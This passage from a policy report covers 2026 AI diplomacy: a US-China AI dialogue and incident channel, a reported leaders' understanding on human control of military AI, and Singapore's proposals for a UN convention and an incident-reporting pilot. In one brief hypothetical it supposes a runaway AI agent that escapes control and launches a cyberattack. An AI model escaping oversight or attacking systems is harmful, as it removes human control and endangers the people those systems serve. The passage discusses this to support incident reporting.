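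In July 2026, the second edition of the Consensus urged leaders of the "global AI powers and companies", who were meeting that year, to agree to share information and collaborate on research. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The timing is weak evidence that the Consensus had influence, because the two governments had already been discussing AI for three years.

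The channel is the closest the two governments have come to an area of mutual interest that both editions name, though how close depends on how they use it. A hotline could help officials establish during a crisis that a cyberattack came from a runaway agent and was not ordered by a government. That would be valuable, but the other side's engineers might still not learn how the agent escaped. The two countries would have to exchange technical reports for that, including on incidents that never became a crisis.

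Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

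If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. Either side could keep such a commitment about conduct without sharing any research, but joint work on verification would help each side check whether the other was keeping it.

### Singapore's two proposals

Singapore made two proposals of its own in the autumn. On 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains that such a convention would be a broad treaty, like the one on climate change, that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation. Balakrishnan's wording was more tentative than that title, and he had put the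 idea as a question at an Asia Society discussion in New York, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He suggested that the world might instead need a body to set common technical standards for AI, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which deals with telecoms networks, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. He also wanted all states, including those without advanced AI models, to have a meaningful stake, and IANS reports that this was part of the UN's appeal for him.

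Nuclear inspectors check what a country has declared, and doing the same for AI would require verification tools that researchers are still developing. A standards body could start sooner, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that Chinese organisations have promoted ITU standards that favoured them and then used trade rules to enforce those standards on foreign companies in China. They describe such misuse as the exception, though American negotiators would probably take it into account.

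Garekar does not credit the Consensus with the idea. That same week, Singapore joined the EU and more than 20 other countries in a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the second, more practical proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders that Finland and Norway hosted to follow up the declaration. He suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would see what worked before considering a wider framework. Wong compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. The Consensus had also used aviation to argue for incident reporting in 2025, but the comparison is common, and Wong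 may have taken it from elsewhere.

Countries have good reason to pool reports of near misses. Suppose a fault in a popular model causes a near miss at 1 in 200 of the organisations using it each year, and investigators need at least two reports to suspect a pattern. A country with 100 organisations using the model has only about a 9% chance of getting that many reports in a year. If ten countries of that size pooled their reports, they would have about a 96% chance.

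The calculation assumes that every organisation reports and that all ten countries describe the fault in the same way. If one country files it under "software error" and another under "loss of control", investigators may never connect the reports. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended a common definition of an AI incident for much the same reason. They also noted that existing databases rely on news articles and so leave out incidents that never become public.

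Wong's plan partly avoids the problem in the payoff tables. Wong pointed out that current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but users also run into serious failures and near misses. A bank or ministry in Singapore has no frontier model secrets to reveal, so it could safely report what went wrong. A pilot could therefore begin without the United States, China or any large developer.

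Users usually see what a system did but not why. Investigators would often need the developer's logs or access to the model to find the cause. Users also can't see what happens inside AI companies, where several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began, so the companies would have to report those themselves.
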